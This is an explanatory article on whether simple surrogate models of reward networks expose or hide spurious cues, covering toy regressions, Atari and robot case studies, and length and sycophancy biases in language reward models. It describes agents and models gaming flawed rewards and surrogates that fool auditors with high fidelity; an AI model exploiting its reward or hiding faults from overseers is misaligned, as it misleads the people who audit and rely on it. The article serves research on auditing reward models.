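# Whether simple surrogates of reward networks expose or hide spurious features

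## Reward networks, spurious cues and surrogate explanations

A reward network is a neural network that outputs a number for how good a state, a piece of behaviour or an answer is. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can write down the reward for a video game, but for many other tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. Engineers therefore train a network on human judgements and use its output as the reward. Developers of language models do the same and call the network a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which tries to describe such a model's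 preferences in words, defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

A reward network can rely on spurious cues, which are input features that accompanied good outcomes in the training data but are not what people wanted to reward. Examples include the length of an answer and the score on a game screen, which Christiano and colleagues blacked out because a network could read the reward directly from it. To find out what a network relies on, analysts often fit a surrogate, which is a small, readable model, such as a tree, a rule list or a weighted sum, that reproduces the network's outputs. The surrogate may expose the spurious cue or hide it behind a plausible rule.

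### How a reward network is learned

The simplest way to train a reward network is regression on examples whose true reward is already known. Training adjusts the network to bring its outputs close to those rewards, usually by reducing the average squared difference. This is little help when nobody can write the reward down, but it suits experiments, where the experimenter knows the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained their networks this way on steps recorded from an expert agent. They expected the result to be more faithful than anything learned from noisy human opinion, but some of the networks still computed the reward in a way that surprised them.

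Where only people can judge, comparing is often easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The training data then contain no rewards at all, only winners and losers. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise contests into scores. Write r(A) for the network's output on clip A, added up over the moments of the clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

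P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so only the difference between the two outputs matters. Equal outputs give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and three points gives 0.95. The Elo system in chess likewise uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

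Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up one term for each comparison:

loss = − sum of log P(chosen over rejected)

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the network gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if it gave that clip 0.05. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

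The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to both changes no prediction, and the data don't determine the reward's zero point. With a language model, both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons constrain only the size of the gap between two rewards, and different features of the answers could produce the same gap.

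### Why a low test error is not enough

Engineers normally check a network on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training. This check can reveal that a network has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a spurious cue, because the cue accompanies good outcomes in the held-out examples too.

The standard example of a spurious cue is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to copy a human driver from camera images, one with the dashboard in view and one with it masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road the masked network drives properly, while the other brakes only when the light is already on. These networks imitate the driver and choose actions themselves. Michaud and colleagues extended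 the example to reward networks, which could learn to give high reward to braking when the light is on, although the driver brakes for other reasons. Recordings of ordinary driving give no evidence against this reward, because the light and the braking always occur together. De Haan and colleagues note that switching the light on or off by hand and watching the driver would settle the question, since the driver ignores the light.

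A network with lower prediction error can even drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reprint driving-simulator results in which a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than a network without it (a perplexity, or prediction error, of 0.834 against 0.989) but covered only about half the distance when it drove.

The problem is harder for reward networks because training an agent amounts to searching for inputs with high outputs, and the search soon reaches inputs unlike those in the test data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured test accuracies of 93 to 98% for reward networks on three simulated robot tasks, but agents trained on these networks did far worse than agents trained on the true reward.

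In language models the best-documented cue is length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, ranks exploiting writing style, and above all length, as the most common way models game their reward. Its explanation is that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, and a simple regularity such as "longer answers tend to be better" survives this compression more easily than a subtle quality such as concision. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated cues, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and expressed confidence, and that each carries some real signal about quality. Using these cues therefore raises test accuracy, so high accuracy does not rule out reliance on them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern as rewarding attributes that predict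 the labels without tracking quality. Training more carefully on the same data does not remove the difficulty because, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes, a limited set of preferences cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

### Surrogates, fidelity and residuals

Suppose a toy reward model responds to just two things about an answer, whether it is correct and whether it is long, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

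network output = 2 × correct + 1 × long

People wanted correctness rewarded, so length is the spurious cue. An auditor cannot see this formula and can only feed in answers and read off numbers. The auditor begins by choosing concept features, the named, human-readable quantities that the surrogate may use as inputs. Suppose the list has one entry, "correct". The auditor takes one answer of each possible kind and fits a weighted sum by least squares, which gives

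surrogate output = 0.5 + 2 × correct

The residual is the network's output minus the surrogate's output on the same input.

| Answer | Network | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, long | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| correct, short | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| wrong, long | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| wrong, short | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the network on a given set of inputs. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate explains:

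R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances of the network's outputs from their mean)

In the toy case, R² is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, but that value applies only to those four answers. If the auditor had collected only long answers, a surrogate with the single feature "correct" would have had an R² of 1, and the constant would have absorbed the effect of length. In real reward models, some of the variance across prompts may also come from free constants that the preference data doesn't determine. A surrogate can gain or lose R² on that part without predicting preferences any better or worse.

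*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) distinguishes a surrogate's accuracy, which is how often it classifies cases correctly, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network. The paper's program, Trepan, builds a decision tree by querying a trained network, including on made-up inputs where there are too few recorded ones. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Fidelity is the measure that matters for an audit, because a surrogate that faithfully copies a bad reward network should look bad too.

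### Why auditors want a short rule

People can read a short rule that approximates a reward network before any agent has trained on the reward. The common alternative is to train an agent and watch what it does, but Michaud and colleagues point out that if the agent misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the agent failed to learn. They would rather find the fault before training, and certainly before deployment. Comparing the network with the true reward is seldom possible, because engineers learn rewards for tasks where nobody can write the true one down.

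They also suggest that rewards may be easier to interpret than agents, because goals in general may be simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger on the way to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict where the ride will end. This seems plausible for people's goals, but it is less clear that it holds for a network that has learned the wrong goal. Such a network may compute its reward from an odd mixture of cues with no short description.

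Learning a readable reward from the start avoids the need for a surrogate. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learned decision trees directly from preferences, found them broadly competitive with neural networks, and argued that the readable structure helps people to trace, verify and explain what an agent does. Such a tree is itself the reward, so there is no separate network for it to misrepresent. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) argues that readable forms can reduce performance and favours explaining a trained network afterwards. A surrogate is one such explanation, so it leaves a gap between the rule that people read and the function that trains the agent.

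### Can a simplified model be trusted?

Researchers disagree about how much that gap matters. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, who fitted decision trees to reward functions in 2019, argued that a simplified model can be a usable explanation. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos required the features most important for single predictions to rank in much the same order as those most important overall. Michaud and colleagues replied that the reward function may have failures that the simplified model does not capture, and they therefore examined the network directly. Because they fitted no surrogates, their experiments do not show one missing a fault. They also warned that their own methods could miss faults.

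*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate that depends on three choices: the questions it must answer, the forms it may take and the measure of error. Once an analyst has fixed all three, the best surrogate's error is a fact about the network. If no permitted surrogate fits well, that error reveals the problem. The problem is harder to detect when several incompatible surrogates fit equally well. Suppose that every correct answer in the toy example is long and every wrong answer short. The network then outputs only 3 and 0, and "3 × correct", "3 × long" and the true formula all reproduce it without error. All three get the same fidelity score, and collecting more answers of the same kind does not help to distinguish them. A high R² therefore supports Russell and Santos's position only where the cue and the legitimate concept vary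 separately in the inputs.

It also matters whether the auditor listed the cue as a feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbots' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score outputs containing those words higher than outputs for the same task without them. OpenAI does not specify whether a learned network produced the signal, so the case is only a parallel. Still, an auditor choosing concept features for a playful, nerdy style would think of humour or enthusiasm well before "mentions a goblin". OpenAI found the cue because users and staff had already noticed it in the chatbots' answers.

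### Three outcomes of an audit

An audit of a network that relies on a spurious cue can end in three ways, and the toy reward model can produce all three.

The cue may appear in the surrogate. If the auditor puts "long" on the list and uses the four answers in the table, least squares recovers 2 × correct + 1 × long exactly. Anyone can then see the weight on length, but a person still has to decide that nobody wanted length rewarded.

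The cue may be absent from the surrogate but still affect the residuals. In the table, when "correct" is the surrogate's only feature, every long answer has a residual of +0.5 and every short one −0.5. The R² of 0.8 shows that something is missing, but the auditor has to sort the residuals by length, or read enough of the answers to notice the pattern, to find out what it is.

A surrogate may also omit the cue and leave almost no trace of it in the residuals. Suppose an audit uses fifty correct and fifty wrong answers, and all but one of the correct answers are long and all but one of the wrong answers are short. The fitted surrogate is 0.02 + 2.96 × correct, with an R² of 0.99, and its weight on correctness includes nearly all of the effect of length. Ninety-eight of the residuals are 0.02 in size. The other two, for the short correct answer and the long wrong one, are almost a full point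 each and are the only hint of the cue. An auditor could easily dismiss them as noise, but an agent trained on the network would still gain a full point by padding a wrong answer.

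## Building test cases from networks with known faults

When a surrogate shows a sensible rule, an auditor cannot tell from the rule alone whether the network is sound or the surrogate has missed a fault. To learn how often a method misses faults, researchers have to test it on networks whose faults they already know.

To build a network with a known fault, the experimenter finds or plants a cue that accompanies reward in the training data, trains the network as usual, and then checks that changing only the cue in some inputs changes the output. This check is important because a network can fail to use a cue that would have helped it, as some networks in published experiments did.

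An experimenter who plants a cue can control how closely it correlates with the reward. A cue found in an existing network is more realistic, but the network may have other, undiscovered faults. If a surrogate points to a different feature, that could be a false alarm or a second real fault. The best-studied cases come from research on reward learning, which did not involve fitting surrogates.

### A network that rewards the absence of a goal

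The simplest case comes from Michaud and colleagues, who trained a reward network on a game played on an 11-by-11 grid of grey squares. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The network receives images of the grid before and after a move. The game's own code takes the goal's position from the first image and checks in the second whether the agent is standing there.

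The trained network matched the true rewards closely. Michaud and colleagues then measured how strongly its output responded to a tiny change in each pixel (gradient saliency). Nearly all of the sensitivity was in the second image, a pattern that does not fit the game's rule. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. In normal play this shortcut always agrees with the game's rule, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent is on top of it.

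The reward network seems to start from 1 and subtract something for every goal block in view. Tests on handmade inputs that could never occur in the game support this guess. When the goal was deleted from the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When the agent covered one goal and a second was visible in the other corner, the reward was close to 0 instead of 1. When many goals were added, the reward was a large negative number.

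This would be a very hard case for a surrogate. An auditor would naturally list "agent covers the goal" as a concept feature. A surrogate with only that feature would have an R² close to 1 and residuals close to zero on every recorded move, but its rule would be wrong.

The fault also did little harm when Michaud and colleagues moved the network to a version of the game with goals in both corners. The network's outputs there were plainly wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, but agents trained on them earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the correct rewards. This is probably because covering either goal leaves fewer goals in view, so reaching a goal still gives the highest available reward. Michaud and colleagues also describe a hypothetical game where the shortcut would be disastrous because touching some object deletes all the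 goals. The network would reward the agent for touching that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest and Breakout

Michaud and colleagues found their second case in two Atari games. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each reward network learned to predict from the four latest frames whether the player had just scored. To see which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the output changed.

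In Breakout the ball mattered most, as it should, but in Seaquest the score display did. Both games show a score, but only Seaquest updates it in time to help predict the reward. Its display changes in the same frame in which the player earns the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels in the corner have changed and doesn't need to read the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later. This makes Breakout a convenient control, since it has the same kind of display and the same training but no reliance on the cue.

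Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning the same networks with the score removed from the screen. The Breakout network's outputs did not change, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. The researchers then trained agents with and without the score display and measured how many points each agent earned.

| Game | Score display | Return, agent trained on true reward | Return, agent trained on learned reward |
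|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |

The other rows make it doubtful that losing the cue caused the drop from 712 to 540. The Seaquest agent trained on the true reward lost nearly half its return, although removing the display cannot have changed that reward. In Breakout, where the network ignored the score, the agent trained on the learned reward lost more than a third. Presumably the agents also saw the altered screen, which may have made the games harder to learn. The figures also lack any measure of the spread between runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

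Michaud and colleagues used these results to caution more generally that a large change in a network's output need not produce a worse agent. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but leaves the best behaviour the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, but it sends the agent to the wrong place. An experimenter therefore has to establish separately whether a network relies on a cue and whether that reliance harms the agent. The Seaquest network clearly relies on the score, but the returns are weak evidence that this reliance hurt the agent.

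### Masking the score

Michaud and colleagues recommended removing the score display whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games. Some researchers had already done so. Christiano and colleagues blanked out the score in all seven of their games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also replaced the score with a black background, and *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) hid both the score and the number of remaining lives. Later, seals (the *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*), a toolkit for testing reward learning, included a ready-made mask for rectangular regions of the screen. Users still have to apply the mask themselves, since most Atari games in seals show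 the score by default.

Masking removes only the cues that someone has thought of. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the reward network for Pong was trained with the score masked, but it still learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won or lost, because it had overfitted to recordings of weak players.

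Masking the score can also provide a test case for surrogates. An experimenter could train two Seaquest networks on the same recordings, one with the score visible and one with it masked. If a surrogate gives the same rule for both, such as "reward when an enemy is destroyed", it has missed the one known difference between them.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward from good data

The Atari and gridworld networks learned from true rewards. Tien and colleagues built test cases from networks that learned from preferences, which is closer to how developers train reward networks in practice. Their tasks used simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm.

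Tien and colleagues generated their preference data without human participants. They recorded an expert agent that acted at random with a probability varied between 0 and 1, so the recordings ranged from good to very poor. They then used the known true reward to label the better recording in every possible pair of 324, which produced 52,326 preferences. For testing, they used 1,770 pairs from 60 separate recordings.

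| Task | Test accuracy of reward network | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward | What the first agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | folded its arm and spun |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | moved the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | turned the end of its arm in circles |

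Tien and colleagues checked whether the agents' training was at fault by having each network score both agents. In Feeding, the network gave its own agent an average reward of 277 and the more successful agent 124. Their true rewards were −27 and 129, so the network did rank the worse behaviour higher. But in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network trained on the most data gave the better agent 816 and its own agent 191, so its own agent's training was mostly at fault.

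The Feeding network uses the correct input but has learned the wrong relationship between that input and the reward. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which grows in every direction from the mouth. The network instead uses the signed difference in position, which is, say, +5 in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −5 behind it, and its reward keeps rising as that number falls, even below 0. Nearly all the recordings show the spoon approaching from the front, where the two quantities rise and fall together. An auditor who listed "distance from spoon to mouth" would therefore get a surrogate that fits the recordings well and looks right.

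Reacher has a more ordinary spurious cue. Its true reward depends on the gap between the tip and the target and on the force applied at the joints. The network also received eight irrelevant inputs, including the joints' speeds, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. When they removed all eight and retrained, the agent improved drastically, and the more they left in, the worse it did. In the recordings, speed correlated only slightly with reward, and the network gave it only a small positive weight. But an agent can spin much faster than anything in the recordings, and at those speeds a small weight produces a large reward. A surrogate fitted to the recordings might omit speed and lose almost no fidelity.

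Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was one the task needs. Tien and colleagues also created a fault by hiding inputs that mattered. When the Feeding network had no information about the food, the agent trained on its reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of trials.

These cases are somewhat less firmly established than the gridworld one, because gradients show how a network responds to very small changes, and retraining without the distractors produces a different network. Tien and colleagues have strong evidence that the original Reacher network relied on speed, since the gradient, the recordings and the spinning all support this, but the evidence is less direct than giving the network an altered input and checking its output.

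They also compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect the best behaviour. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recordings (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that trained agents visited (0.707 against 0.598). In the same way, a surrogate with higher fidelity on recorded data could easily be a worse guide to what an agent will find.

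### Newer experiments with planted cues

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) have since planted cues more systematically, using six small grid games in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. "Offline" means that the network learns from a fixed set of recordings. In three of the games, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. The water is calm after an agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so a network can mistake calm water for success, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal usually appears in one place, or the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow. The misleading arrangement holds in 90% of the training games.

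Some networks learned to reward the planted cue and others did not, even in the same game. In a game where the agent has to cross a row of lava, standard training gave an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83 over five runs that differed only in their random starting point. Chen and colleagues attribute the spread to how often the network learned to reward the cue. An experimenter therefore has to check each network. The variation is also useful because it can produce pairs of networks with the same design and data, only one of which is faulty, and a good explanation method should tell them apart.

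In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) planted a spurious colour cue in a task where a robot should handle the larger of two cubes on a table. In each training task the larger cube always has the same colour, so size and colour predict the preferences equally well. At test time the colours swap. A network that uses only size will still get every comparison right, while one that uses only colour will get them all wrong, so accuracy after the swap roughly measures how much a network relies on colour.

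With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 100% to 5% in the pulling task, which means almost pure reliance on colour, and from 83% to 17% in the picking task. The results for placing (98% to 46%) and pushing (100% to 61%) are harder to interpret, since a network that mixes both features would look the same as an average over three runs that relied on different features. When the networks received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, pushing accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%, so the network hardly used the cue even though it was perfect.

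Hwang and colleagues also trained one network on all four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two. Accuracy in pulling after the swap rose from 5% to 59%, and it reached about 98% when the training data also included a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger". These networks range from relying almost entirely on colour to barely relying on it. A surrogate that works should give colour less weight as that reliance falls.

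*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a similar set-up in which the experimenters know which features matter. Its simulated people care about up to five features, including the robot's distance from a laptop and the angle of a mug. Networks trained without special precautions became sensitive to irrelevant parts of the scene, and penalizing that sensitivity improved their predictions.

Experimenters can use the same method to plant a harmless pattern or something like a gender bias in a language reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) planted a cue using lists of five foods, from which the model had to choose the odd one out. In one training set, four items were always fruits and the fifth was not, so "choose whatever isn't a fruit" worked every time. On lists built around other groups, the model often did no better than chance (20%). The "not a fruit" rule would produce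 that result on lists of four vegetables and a sauce, because none of the items is a fruit. But a model that had learned nothing transferable would also score 20%, so low accuracy alone does not confirm that the model learned the planted rule. Lists with a single fruit among vegetables would be more informative, because the planted rule would score the fruit, which is the right answer, below the vegetables.

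### Biases in current language reward models

Robots and grid games make clean test cases, but most reward networks in use today score text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five language reward models for faults that nobody had planted. Three come from Skywork's second series, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

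The test for length used school mathematics questions, each with three answers: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. It measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
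| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model has the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer ones are biased towards short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. An auditor who assumes that reward models favour long answers would now often be wrong.

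On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, all five models tended to give higher rewards to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. This includes the four models that gave lower rewards to padded mathematics answers. Both results can hold, since long answers in the benchmark may simply be better, and mathematics may be a special case. But a surrogate fitted to the benchmark could easily give length a positive weight even though padding a correct solution lowers its reward. Padding also changes more than length, because it spreads the same information over more words.

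Overconfidence was easier to test. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer without changing the rest. Adding the phrase to the correct answer made the models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. For sycophancy, they kept only the questions that a model got right unaided, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then chose the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Answer order also mattered. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last in the list, although on another set it didn't differ.

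The evidence for the fifth bias, towards the style of particular language models, is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because Fein and colleagues did not rewrite the same content in another model's style.

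Some of these biases are much easier to remove than others. To remove the length bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the network's internal activity over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and deleted the activity along that direction before the network computed its reward. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56% to 76%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method greatly reduced the penalty on hedging and partly reduced the effect of answer order. An experimenter could use a network before and after this treatment as a matched pair, much like the masked and unmasked Seaquest networks.

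Deleting a direction worked less well for sycophancy, because the user is often right. On the mathematics questions, deleting the "agreement direction" from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions from 60% to 42%. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 69% to 25%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with useful information, and argue the same of model style. Stated confidence is a mixed case. When they attached labels such as "confidence: high" to answers, the label that Skywork-Llama-8B preferred carried some information about whether it had got the question right, and deleting the confidence directions removed most of that information.

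Whether a preference counts as a fault also depends on what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore measures how strongly a feature predicts a reward model's choices and human choices on the same edited pairs of answers. If the feature predicts the model's choices more strongly than people's, the model is over-reliant on it, even if the feature was only modestly associated with its training labels.

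Correcting one fault can also bring out another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small language model on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B with an added penalty for length. The small model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. An experimenter who uses a corrected language reward model as the "sound" half of a pair should therefore also check cues other than the one corrected.

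### What each case can test

How hard a case is for a surrogate depends mainly on whether an auditor would think to name the cue, whether the cue is visible in the input, and whether it can vary separately from the legitimate concept.

| Cue | Would an auditor name it? | Is it visible in the input? | Can it vary separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal in view, gridworld (Michaud and colleagues) | Perhaps, but "agent covers the goal" comes to mind first | Yes | Only in hand-made inputs |
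| Score display, Seaquest (Michaud and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, unless masked | By editing the screen |
| Signed distance, Feeding (Tien and colleagues) | Probably not, since "distance" sounds right | Yes, as a number | Only with the spoon behind the head, which is rare in the recordings |
| Joint speed, Reacher (Tien and colleagues) | Yes, from the list of inputs | Yes, as a number | Yes, and it already does in the recordings |
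| Cube colour (Hwang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | By swapping the colours |
| Answer length (Fein and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | By rewriting, which changes other things too |
| Agreement with the user (Fein and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, from prompt and answer together | By changing the user's suggestion |
| Model style (Fein and colleagues) | Unlikely | Only through statistics | Nobody has yet shown how |

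Cube colour is the fairest starting point. If the auditor lists colour and supplies scenes with the colours swapped, but the surrogate still attributes reward to size, the method has failed an easy test. Seaquest suits a test in which the auditor doesn't list the cue "score changed", because "enemy destroyed" is a natural substitute for it. Running the same audit on Breakout, where the network doesn't use the score display, then shows whether the method wrongly flags the display.

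The feeding case tests a problem that adding features alone would not fix, because the surrogate needs both the signed quantity and examples from behind the patient's head. The gridworld case is harder because recorded play cannot separate its two rules, so a method that uses only recordings will fail however good its features are. Length is the most practical of the language cases because words are easy to count and the five models differ in the sign of its effect. If an auditor reports that all five reward long answers, the audit has probably measured the data rather than the networks.

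## How a surrogate hides a feature it was not given

If an auditor of the Seaquest network lists "enemy destroyed" as a feature but forgets that the score display also changes, the surrogate will probably still fit well. How well it fits depends on how closely the two events are correlated.

### The arithmetic of a missing feature

Suppose a reward network computes

r = a·x + b·z

where x is a legitimate concept and z is a cue. Both are standardised, which means rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the weights a and b are comparable. Write ρ for the correlation between x and z, which is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if they always move in opposite directions.

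Because of this correlation, x partly predicts z. The best linear prediction of z from x is ρ·x, so

z = ρ·x + u

where u is the part of z that x cannot predict. It has a variance of 1 − ρ² and no correlation with x. Substituting this into the network's formula gives

r = (a + bρ)·x + b·u

A surrogate that has only x to work with cannot represent u. Least squares therefore fits a slope of a + bρ and leaves a residual of b·u, with variance b²(1 − ρ²). Statisticians call the extra bρ in the slope omitted-variable bias. The share of variance explained is

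R² = (a + bρ)² / ((a + bρ)² + b²(1 − ρ²))

For example, let x be "enemy destroyed" and z be "score digits change", with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. These weights are invented, because Michaud and colleagues did not fit a formula like this to the real network.

| Correlation ρ | Fitted slope on "enemy destroyed" | Residual variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
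| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

When the correlation between the display and enemy destruction is 0.95, the surrogate is "reward = 0.96 × enemy destroyed" and explains 94% of the variance, although about four-fifths of that slope comes from the display. When the correlation is 0.5, the surrogate clearly fits poorly, and an auditor would look for a missing feature.

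Suppose the agent is deployed in a version of the game with a faulty display, whose digits change constantly but freeze whenever an enemy explodes. If the correlation flips to −0.95, the slope becomes 0.2 − 0.76, or −0.56. The network's reward now falls as more enemies are destroyed, but the surrogate still predicts a rise of 0.96. The surrogate's R² on the new frames is about −5.3, so it predicts worse than always predicting the mean reward would.

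### Why a close fit cannot clear a network

The network's weight on the display is 0.8 in every row of the table, but as the display's correlation with the concept rises, the surrogate fits better and the residual shows less of the display's effect. Even for a network that rewarded only the display, the surrogate's R² would be ρ², which is 0.90 at a correlation of 0.95. A sound network that rewarded destroyed enemies with a weight of 0.96, plus a little unrelated variation, would produce the same slope and R² as the faulty network in the table. High fidelity on ordinary data therefore doesn't show that a network is free of spurious features. Statistical tests on the residual can help, but only if the data contain enough frames in which one event occurs without the other.

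In the extreme case, where the correlation is exactly 1, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using entirely different features from the model it explains. In their example, two inputs always agree, as length and correctness did in the toy case, so the surrogate can use the permitted input while the model uses the prohibited one. They also proved that misleading surrogates exist when the inputs are not identical, if the permitted features can reconstruct the prohibited ones well enough.

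They also tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They built a classifier that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail, and fitted three surrogates to it, two of which could not use race or gender. Forty-one law students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

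| What the student saw | Race and gender included? | Past jail terms and missed court dates included? | Agreement with classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be explained by the small sample. The surrogate that revealed race and gender and the one that students trusted most differed in fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 56 defendants in a test set of about 8,000. Lakkaraju and Bastani's classifier was a set of rules rather than a reward network. They left the features out on purpose, but an auditor who never thinks of a cue leaves it out just as completely.

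Correlations around 0.95 do occur in preference data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, human ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. A surrogate with correctness as its only feature would absorb nearly everything else that made raters call an answer helpful. Length has a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness in the same dataset. If a reward model had weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on length, a surrogate without length would have an R² of about 0.1 on these answers, making it obvious that something was missing. The same omission could be almost invisible in a dataset where length and helpfulness were highly correlated.

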